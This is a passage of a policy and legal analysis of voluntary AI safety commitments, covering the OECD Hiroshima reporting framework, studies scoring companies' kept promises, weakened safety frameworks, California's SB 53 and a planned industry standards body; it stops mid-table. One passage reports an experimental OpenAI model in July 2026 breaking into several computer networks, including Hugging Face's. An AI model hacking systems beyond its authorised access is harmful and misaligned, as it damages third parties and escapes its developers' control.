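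Bogen and colleagues found that most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out, so readers might be unable to tell whether a company had tested for years or only intended to start next year. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave numbers, such as error rates, that would show whether the programmes worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the wording of the questions, because a company can truthfully answer "Does your organization do X?" without saying how, how often or how well.

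They also describe a paradox in which companies that face intense public scrutiny, and have plenty of staff to write a full answer, may give less detail than others and point to documents they control. About a third of all filers relied heavily on links. Smaller organisations, which had less material to link to, tended to answer in the form itself.

One remedy they propose is for each organisation to say which parts of its report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was, when they did the work and what they found. The statement would still be the organisation's own account, but the named auditor could deny a false claim, as the laboratory could under the redrafted testing clause.

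### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, with small and medium-sized enterprises particularly in mind (OECD, 2026). The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven themes but has 31 numbered questions, many with tick boxes and follow-up questions. It is still a single form, but the OECD marks each question as suitable for model developers, application developers (who build products on a model) or deployers, so that an organisation can concentrate on the questions relevant to it.

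Some of the new questions are a clear improvement. The OECD now asks how an organisation sets the threshold at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", a term the G7 left undefined in action 1. It also asks who has the authority to release a system, what evidence they need and who has to sign off. The company that skipped its test could still lie in its answers, but it could no longer rely on a general sentence about testing.

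Tick boxes make it much easier to compare two companies' answers. A reader can see which of them say they use independent red-teaming, and whether a government safety institute took part. But a company that allows one afternoon of outside testing on one model can tick the same box as a company that gives outsiders three months with every model. Readers need the written follow-up answers to see how much testing took place.

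A few of the boxes on copyright read more like a legal defence than a safeguard. One is "Engage in AI training that comprises a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". Another describes data cleaning as part of a "transformative" process, a term American lawyers use to argue for fair use. A company that ticks these boxes is asserting that its training is lawful, which does not help a novelist whose books it uses. The boxes on excluding data from pirate sites and naming a contact for complaints would help her more.

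More than 50 organisations pledged to complete the new form. The OECD's list (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI but not Anthropic. Organisations had to submit the form by 1 September to be included in the OECD's next analysis.

By 30 November the OECD had published 35 new reports, 31 of them on 2 October. It doesn't give submission dates, so its list can't show exactly who met the deadline, though most of those 31 organisations presumably did. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, apparently Google, and Anthropic, which hadn't pledged. Only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had a new report on the list. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but had none. Amazon had also pledged to join the first round, due on 15 April 2025, but its report didn't appear until 31 October of that year.

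At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round have filed again, which is a decent rate for voluntary, unpaid reporting. Which country hosts the G7 also seems to affect who takes part. None of the 2025 reports came from France, but ten of the new ones did, in the year of the French presidency.

The OECD has started to analyse the new reports in a series of blog posts. The first is *Inside AI risk management*, and the second, *Governing agentic AI*, deals with systems that can plan and act on their own. By early December 2026, the OECD did not appear to have published the full review.

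### Should anyone rank the reports?

Participants objected when the Tokyo researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports. They made a similar objection to the OECD, arguing that a ranking "could penalise honesty and deter participation".

Scoring the reports could discourage candor if scorers deduct points for every gap a company admits. For example, one company might report that an outside laboratory tested two of its three new models and that there was no time to test the third. Another might write only that it tests its models rigorously. The second company would score higher, and the first would have a reason to write more vaguely the next year or, since reporting is voluntary, not to file at all.

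Another argument for making reports comparable concerns incentives. Bogen and colleagues argue that a company with better practices than its rivals has less reason to report if outsiders can't see the difference. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* refers to the hope that voluntary disclosures will become a body of evidence that is "comparable, repeatable, and usable for policymakers", which is hard to achieve if every organisation answers in its own way.

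At least one participant seems open to competition. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, which filed in both rounds and contributed to version 2.0, wrote a July 2026 article for the OECD's blog titled *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. But transparency can only be a competitive advantage if customers have some way of comparing the reports to tell which company is more transparent.

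The participants are right to oppose ranking companies by how safe they say they are, because such a ranking would reward boasting as long as nobody verifies the answers. This argument is weaker against scoring how specific the answers are. A scorer could give points for naming the laboratory, the dates, the version tested and the tests not done, and the company that admitted its gap would then score higher than the one that wrote "rigorously". Such a score could still reward invented details, so it would measure openness rather than safety. It would also only make sense among similar organisations, not between OpenAI and a school.

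Bogen and colleagues recommend more fixed questions, some numerical data, and filters that let readers sort reports by an organisation's size and role, but they do not ask for a ranking. Version 2.0 makes some of these changes. Participants can't prevent others from scoring their reports, because the OECD publishes every report in full. Outside researchers already grade the leading developers, using evidence that the companies did not write themselves.

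## What outside checks have found about kept and broken promises

Outside researchers who grade AI companies still work mostly from documents that the companies publish, but unlike the OECD, they judge whether those documents show that the companies kept their promises. The fullest study so far, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on the eight commitments made to the White House in 2023. The companies were the 15 that had signed by September 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

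### Turning eight promises into 30 questions

The White House commitments do not specify how much testing, reporting or research is enough. Wang and colleagues therefore took 30 excerpts from them, two to seven per commitment, and turned each into an indicator that a company either meets or doesn't. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

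Two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 117, almost a quarter, and the whole team then settled these cases. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. If two careful readers of the same documents disagree that often, two managers at the same company could easily disagree about whether it had kept its commitments.

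The commitment on protecting model weights produced three indicators:

| Wording of the commitment | What a company had to show | Who showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and working with weights "in an appropriately secure environment" | Cybersecurity practices that protect its weights | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A "robust insider threat detection program" | That it has such a programme | Anthropic |
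| Limiting access to people "whose job function requires it" | That only relevant staff can reach the weights | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Anthropic met two of the three indicators, scoring 67%. It had described its security measures for weights, and its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. The same policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights, so the team scored it zero on the third. Nvidia scored zero on all three. It sells relevant security services to its customers but had not clearly said that it used them on its own models.

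Wang and colleagues report two averages for this commitment. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The detailed results give 23%, and the tables behind them show only 10 companies scoring zero, because Palantir gets full marks by default as a company that does not develop frontier models.

### What the scores can and cannot prove

Across all 30 indicators the average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments differ even more:

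| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The figure for labelling is inflated because the team gave full marks to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Without these default points and Palantir's, the overall average would fall to about 50%.

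The study's main limitation is that a zero means only that the team found no public proof. Companies had promised to publish something under just one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, so a company could have fully kept the other seven and still scored zero on them.

A low score is more likely to reflect secrecy rather than negligence on some commitments than on others. Companies have strong reasons of their own to protect their model weights, and good reasons not to tell thieves how they do it, so the low score on that commitment probably reflects secrecy more than negligence. By contrast, a reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so most of the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment probably had no such scheme for their AI systems. Salesforce, for example, took credit for its rewards programme but had not specified that it covered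 its AI.

Public reporting is the fairest test because the companies promised to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. Only five published safety evaluations that satisfied the team, and only five published red-teaming results. A score of zero here comes close to a broken promise, although the team's standard was demanding. Nvidia, for example, had published safety results but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and got no point for safety evaluations. A company could also object that its model fell outside the commitments, which covered only models more powerful than those that existed when it signed.

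A passing score can also mislead. The companies promised outside red-teaming for every major public release of the covered models, but Nvidia earned its point by taking part in a public red-teaming event. The company that skipped a test as its launch date approached could have earned the same point if it had documented a different test.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate such commitments:

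1. State a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it.
2. Fit each commitment to the company or to its role in the supply chain. Asking a company that develops no models to guard its model weights makes little sense.
3. Make public verification possible, for instance by having each company report after six months on what it did for each commitment.

The third would do most to fix the problem that limited their own study. If companies had promised to publish proof, a score of zero would have meant a broken promise. But the companies would write these reports themselves, so someone would still have to check them. Wang and colleagues found that companies had not always kept the commitments they claimed to have kept. Meta, for example, said it had met the commitment to share information by releasing material publicly, but the team counted only information that went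 beyond public disclosure.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The central Seoul commitment is easier to check, because companies promised a public document by a known date, the summit in France in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that 12 of the 20 signatories have published a safety framework. Ten of these were among the 16 companies that signed at Seoul, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later.

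The count seems to have stopped at twelve companies. METR listed the same twelve when xAI's framework was still a draft, before xAI published the full version in August 2025. Williams and Freund still counted twelve in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, found that two of the missing companies, Mistral AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still published nothing.

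The frameworks should also include what the companies promised at Seoul, which was to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. It reports that only six had capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development.

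| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework with all three elements | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A framework that lacks at least one | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Another document on AI governance or safety | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

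METR compared documents and did not judge who had complied. Some of the gaps may also be defensible. For example, Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and a company might think that a model it never releases does little harm.

The last row contains the clearest breaches in this field. 01.AI and Minimax have a partial excuse, because the UK and Republic of Korea governments added the later signatories to their list only on 7 February 2025, days before the summit. The other four had almost nine months to comply. They could argue that their models were never advanced enough to count as frontier AI, but that would leave it unclear why they signed.

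Mistral AI came last of nine companies in the 2026 index. It replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its weights, so its customers can build in the controls they need, and it argues that outsiders can scrutinise such models. That is a reasonable objection to some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta published one after releasing the weights of its own models.

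### How good the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These numbers do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which asked for much less than a nuclear regulator would. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing answer on every criterion. At least on paper, it could do so without inventing anything. The gap was widest on governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. AI companies could borrow governance practices from other industries, where boards and auditors have overseen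 risk for decades. By contrast, nobody yet has a proven way to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

The scores do bear on one Seoul promise, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The companies did not promise that outsiders could make this assessment. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Without definitions, a critic can hardly ever prove that a company broke a promise not to release a model with unacceptable risks.

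It is even harder to find out whether staff follow the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", but Anthropic's rating comes from the company's own answer to a survey, and the institute says it has to assume that official reports are truthful. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how an outsider could do better. The company would first turn its general commitments into controls, which are specific internal procedures that are either carried out or not. For example, a promise to test before release might become a rule that nobody can launch a model without a signed test report. The reviewer could then ask for each model's report, which a company that had skipped the test would be unable to provide.

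### Promises that companies weakened

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In August it wrote only that it "may" give qualified outsiders fuller versions of its publications. The February text also said xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but the August version changed this to "may notify".

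Google DeepMind made the third version of its safety framework vaguer in several places. One threshold had applied to models that substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, but the new version referred only to "historical rates". The company also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. If every developer did this, each could cite the others to justify lower standards. The Future of Life Institute does, however, credit the revision with covering manipulation, misalignment and models that the company uses internally.

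The Seoul signatories had promised to publish changes and the reasons for them. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either company for its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or merely wanted more freedom.

Anthropic did give reasons when it made the most disputed change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version that no longer contained this language. It also moved its strictest security standard, designed to stop governments from stealing model weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

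Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: tests had turned out too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments were moving slowly in a climate hostile to regulation, and one company could not meet the highest safety requirements on its own. Williams and Freund also cite the policy's argument that less careful developers could take the lead if Anthropic stopped while others carried on. In return, Anthropic promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to publish a list of safety goals and publicly grade its progress against them.

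Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, researchers who publish with the think tank GovAI, were also negative at first but later took a more favourable view. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they fault Anthropic for letting people believe the old promise was firmer than it was, and they worry that competitors will weaken their commitments too without adding the new reports.

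Judged by the Seoul commitments, Anthropic followed the rule on how to change a framework but weakened its promise to stop if it could not keep risks below its thresholds. Williams and Freund say it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally. That is a serious loss, but keeping the old wording and releasing a dangerous model anyway would have been worse.

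The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. With Anthropic, that makes four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three elements in December 2025. The institute's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and Axios notes that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Its grades for safety frameworks draw partly on SaferAI's evidence, so they do not independently confirm SaferAI's scores. But anyone can check the reported changes by comparing the old and new texts.

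### Models released without a safety report

Companies have also released models without the reports that outsiders expected. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limitations. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card once the model was generally available. It published a short one about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

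OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report of its own. A spokesperson said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

Both companies defended themselves by how they classified their models, one as "experimental" and the other as "not frontier". In 2023 they had promised the White House reports on significant new releases of the models the promise covered, and both defenses rest on arguable readings of it. But people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first weeks faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. A drafter could close this gap by making the report due on the day people outside the company can first use the model.

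### Would the companies have done the same anyway?

A company that keeps a promise may only be doing what it had already planned. Wang and colleagues can't rule this out, because they scored each company only once, after it had signed, and had no other companies for comparison. Their results suggest that the companies already differed before signing. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. Two months can hardly explain the gap, and the team suspects that the first group's practices already matched the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

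The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish a framework, or at least to publish it sooner. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in early February 2025, just before the deadline, though this doesn't show that they tested any model differently. Anthropic had already published its policy eight months before the summit, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, so these three companies were promising something they already did.

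Three Chinese developers, Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. None of the five has published a framework. Signing made no visible difference among these companies, though the sample is too small to prove much. The Future of Life Institute thinks Chinese developers' safety practices largely reflect Chinese regulation.

A proper test would score signatories and similar companies that didn't sign, both before and after the signing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signatories' scores rose from 30% to 53% while the others' rose from 20% to 35%. The signatories gained 23 points and the others 15, so the code could account for at most about 8 points. That estimate assumes the two groups would have improved at the same pace without the code. The bigger problem is that nearly all the leading Western developers signed, so there are almost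 no similar companies to compare them with.

Evidence from inside the companies could be more convincing. The best would be a record of a decision that cost money, such as minutes showing that managers postponed a launch because the company had promised a test. Anthropic has given weaker evidence by stating that its policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This statement is more credible than most because Anthropic admits in the same document that other parts of the policy failed. But Anthropic wrote the policy for itself before the Seoul summit, so the statement supports the idea that a written promise can change a company's behaviour but doesn't show that an international code did.

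Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the transparency of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that these codes mostly cover, fell in 2025 after improving the year before. The companies' promises to report publicly were still in place, but they were not enough to prevent the decline.

The frameworks may have had their largest effect through legislation. According to Williams and Freund, they served as a foundation for the EU's rules on the most capable models and for laws in California and New York. These laws make it harder to judge the effect of the voluntary promises from now on, because a company that publishes a framework in 2026 may be keeping a promise it made at Seoul, obeying a law, or both.

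## How a voluntary promise can become enforceable in law

Breaking a voluntary promise can bring a company legal trouble through the state laws that grew out of the safety frameworks, laws against misleading customers and investors, contracts, and industry bodies with the power to punish their members. None of these makes the Hiroshima Code itself binding. A court applies some other rule and treats the company's promise as part of the evidence.

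The company that skipped its test had endorsed a code, said so on its website, and told the OECD that it tests every model before release. It may also have made a similar statement in a prospectus or a sales contract. Where the company made the statement often matters more in law than which code the statement refers to.

### Misleading customers

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it. To show deception, the FTC must prove that a company said or left out something likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that this was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed.

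A company that breaks a promise to run a test hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, because it may have sincerely planned to run the test and changed its mind later. But if it still states on its website that "we test every model before release" after releasing an untested one, that statement is false. Its answer to the OECD could therefore cause it more trouble than its endorsement of the code, because the answer is a statement of fact made on a known date. Few customers have ever visited the OECD's website, though, and the FTC would still have to show that the statement mattered to them.

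The FTC has used section 5 in a case about a voluntary code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. One of the charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory group for online advertisers. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. A first violation normally leads only to an order, often lasting 20 years, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder for the FTC to recover customers' money. The company in the example might well pay nothing for a first violation, and more than $50,000 per violation if it then broke the order.

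American states have similar laws, some with fines for a first offence. In California the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and the total can be large if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation. In 2002 the state's supreme court allowed a false-advertising suit against Nike over press releases and letters about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had argued that it was taking part in a public debate, not advertising. It settled for $1.5 million the next year. An AI developer that publicly defends its safety record could also face the argument that its statements are advertising.

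The EU has a rule written specifically for codes of conduct. Under article 6(2)(b) of its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a code is misleading if four conditions hold:

1. the company undertook to be bound by the code;
2. the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified";
3. the company indicated in its marketing or other dealings with consumers that the code binds it;
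4. the breach is likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as buying a subscription, that they would not otherwise have taken.

Most of the Hiroshima Code would fail the first two conditions. The G7 called it voluntary guidance, so a company that endorses it has hardly undertaken to be bound, and a clause about testing "as appropriate" is neither firm nor easy to verify. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by a certain summit would do much better. But a company would also have to mention the promise to consumers, and the directive doesn't protect business customers.

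National authorities enforce the directive and can impose fines. In many EU countries, consumer groups and competitors can also seek a court order to stop the practice. Consumers can claim compensation or end the contract. A court can also order the company to produce evidence that its factual claims are true, which would help greatly in the case of the skipped test because the company holds the records.

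The directive also bans some claims whether or not they influence anyone. One is a false claim to have signed a code. A company that advertised itself as a signatory of the Dumfries House Principles would risk breaking this rule, since the organisers list no signatories. Another is a false claim to have a public body's approval. A salesperson who presented a listing on the OECD's brand page as a safety certificate could break that rule, and no one would need to examine any safety tests to show it.

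### Misleading investors

Companies that sell shares must not mislead investors about anything important. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors can both sue companies that do. In an ordinary securities fraud case, investors must prove a material false statement, intent or recklessness, reliance on the statement, and a loss when the truth came out. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss. Buyers in a company's first public offering can sue over a false statement in the registration document without proving intent.

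This matters more now than when companies signed the early codes. OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026), and Anthropic has prepared a prospectus too. Their lawyers will have to decide how to describe safety commitments that the companies made when they had less at stake.

American courts often decline to hold companies liable for vague statements. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after an inquiry into his expenses and his relationship with a contractor, and shareholders sued, claiming that the company had misled them by promoting its code of ethics. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2017. It called such a code "inherently aspirational", since a company that publishes one is not guaranteeing that everybody follows it. The Hiroshima Code repeatedly says what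 companies "should" do, which would make the same defence easy for a company's lawyers to raise.

The more factual a claim is, the greater the legal risk. In 2019 a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports, and of manipulating safety audits. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle. An AI developer that falsely told investors that an independent laboratory had tested a model would be in a similar position.

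Warnings in a prospectus give a company only limited protection. A warning that it "may" fail to meet its safety commitments is misleading if it already has. An appeals court accepted that argument against Google's parent company in 2021, in a case about a security flaw that Google had kept secret.

Securities law, however, protects people who buy shares. It does not compensate the customer harmed by the untested model, or investors if the news leaves the share price unchanged.

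### Contracts and public purchasing

A public pledge is rarely a contract, because the company makes it to the world in general and gets nothing definite in return. A customer can make the promise binding by writing it into a purchase agreement. If the company then breaks it, the customer can claim damages for its loss and may be able to end the agreement. Outsiders usually can't sue for the breach, even if it harmed them.

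A clause stating that "the supplier will comply with the Hiroshima Code" would be binding but achieve little, because the Code mostly makes recommendations. A careful buyer would copy the two or three actions it cares about into the contract, change "should" to "will", and add a right to see the test reports. It might also set a sum the supplier must pay for each missed test, because the resulting loss is hard to prove. A hospital group or a bank can negotiate terms like these, but someone with a monthly subscription has to accept the supplier's standard terms, which usually limit its liability.

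Governments are the buyers best placed to make a voluntary standard binding, because they can put the same clause into many contracts at once. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim of compliance to get paid can then owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, under the False Claims Act. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, usually between 15% and 30%. The Justice Department has used the act to enforce cybersecurity standards that bind contractors only through their contracts. In 2025, the defence company Raytheon and a successor business agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had not met such standards. An AI testing standard could be enforced the same way once an agency wrote it into its contracts.

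OpenAI needed the California attorney general's clearance to restructure in 2025, and he obtained security commitments in return. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Like the foreign-investment committee, the attorney general had leverage because the company needed his approval, but few governments have that kind of leverage over a developer.

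### Laws that penalise a company for breaking its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It comes closest to making the Seoul commitments enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. As the text on Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows, such a company can owe up to $1 million per violation if it

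- fails to publish a required document;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, for example about whether it complies with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

The voluntary codes lack the last of these. The attorney general only has to show that the company didn't follow its written framework, not that a customer read it or that an investor lost money. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

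Only the attorney general can sue for noncompliance, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers also softened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly summary of the amendments.

The lower penalty makes little difference to a company's calculation. In the earlier example of a $10 million test, the company runs the test if the chance of exposure is at least 20%. If exposure always brought a $1 million fine, that threshold would fall to 19.5%, and a $10 million fine would lower it to 16%. SB 53 probably has more effect by raising the chance of exposure, because it protects safety employees who report serious dangers to the authorities.

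That protection may not cover employees who take their concerns to an outside evaluator, because an evaluator is not an authority. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Incident reports under SB 53 don't reach the public, since the bill exempts them from California's public records law, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley.

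SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks, including that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Lawmakers had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, which means death or injury when a model escapes its developer's control.

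The larger weakness is that each company still writes its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. If such arguments succeed, companies have a reason to keep their frameworks ambiguous.

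A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that SB 53 covers. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary text. Penalising a company for falling short of the voluntary text would be much harder, although a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still break the law wherever it appeared.

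New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. They could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can enforce it yet. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* reports that Illinois has passed a similar law.

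The federal government could still block state AI laws such as SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was asking whether it could override them. California's attorney general and 23 others objected to the FCC's inquiry, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Ziosi's report advised California on how to implement it.

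### An industry body with the power to punish

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a plan Demis Hassabis published in July, under which industry would provide most of the money. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) had proposed something similar in April.

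The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Bodies like it can investigate members, fine them and shut them out of the market (Cato Institute, 2026). FINRA's threats work because brokers can hardly do business without membership, and because the SEC, a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

The AI version has neither advantage so far. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They now hope to start the Standards Authority for Frontier AI on their own by early 2027. Its tasks would include certifying auditors and setting rules for testing and incident reports, but nobody has said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

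李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planned AI safety organization would specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. It could decide, for instance, which tests are "appropriate" for which models. But it could bind members only through the membership agreement, so a company facing a large fine could resign, unless customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with non-members.

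Smaller competitors dislike the plan. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Noovo Info's *Tout savoir sur le code de bonne conduite signé par les géants* (2026) reports that France's Mistral AI also accuses the American companies of wanting to write their own rules and protect their lead. Both companies have an obvious commercial interest, and neither has published a strong safety framework of its own. They still have a point, since large companies can afford the tests more easily.

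Their complaint is also a legal one, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a maker of gas burners sue an industry association that had refused its product a seal of approval. Gas companies in the association would not supply gas to burners without the seal, and the maker alleged that the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors. If the new authority refused to approve an open model from Mistral, and Google's cloud service then declined to host it, Mistral could make much the same argument. Making exclusion more damaging would therefore help the authority enforce promises, but it would also make the exclusion look more like a boycott.

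An agreement to slow down development would be riskier still, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less. According to a comment from the Mercatus Center, the US FTC and Justice Department have withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors and asked in February 2026 whether to write new ones. Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) reports that the body these three companies are working to create might need a law to avoid competition problems.

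In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and want safety talks structured without one. They are probably right to reject a general exemption. Companies can share test methods and incident reports without agreeing on prices or release dates, and antitrust law has long tolerated open, evidence-based safety standards. A joint slowdown in development would be much harder to defend without permission from Congress.

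### Two promises compared

Suppose the company had made one of two promises and then released its new model without the test. The vague promise is "We test our models for serious risks before release, as appropriate." The precise one is "An independent laboratory tests every new model for biological risks before we release it."

| Route | Vague promise | Precise promise |
|---|---|---|
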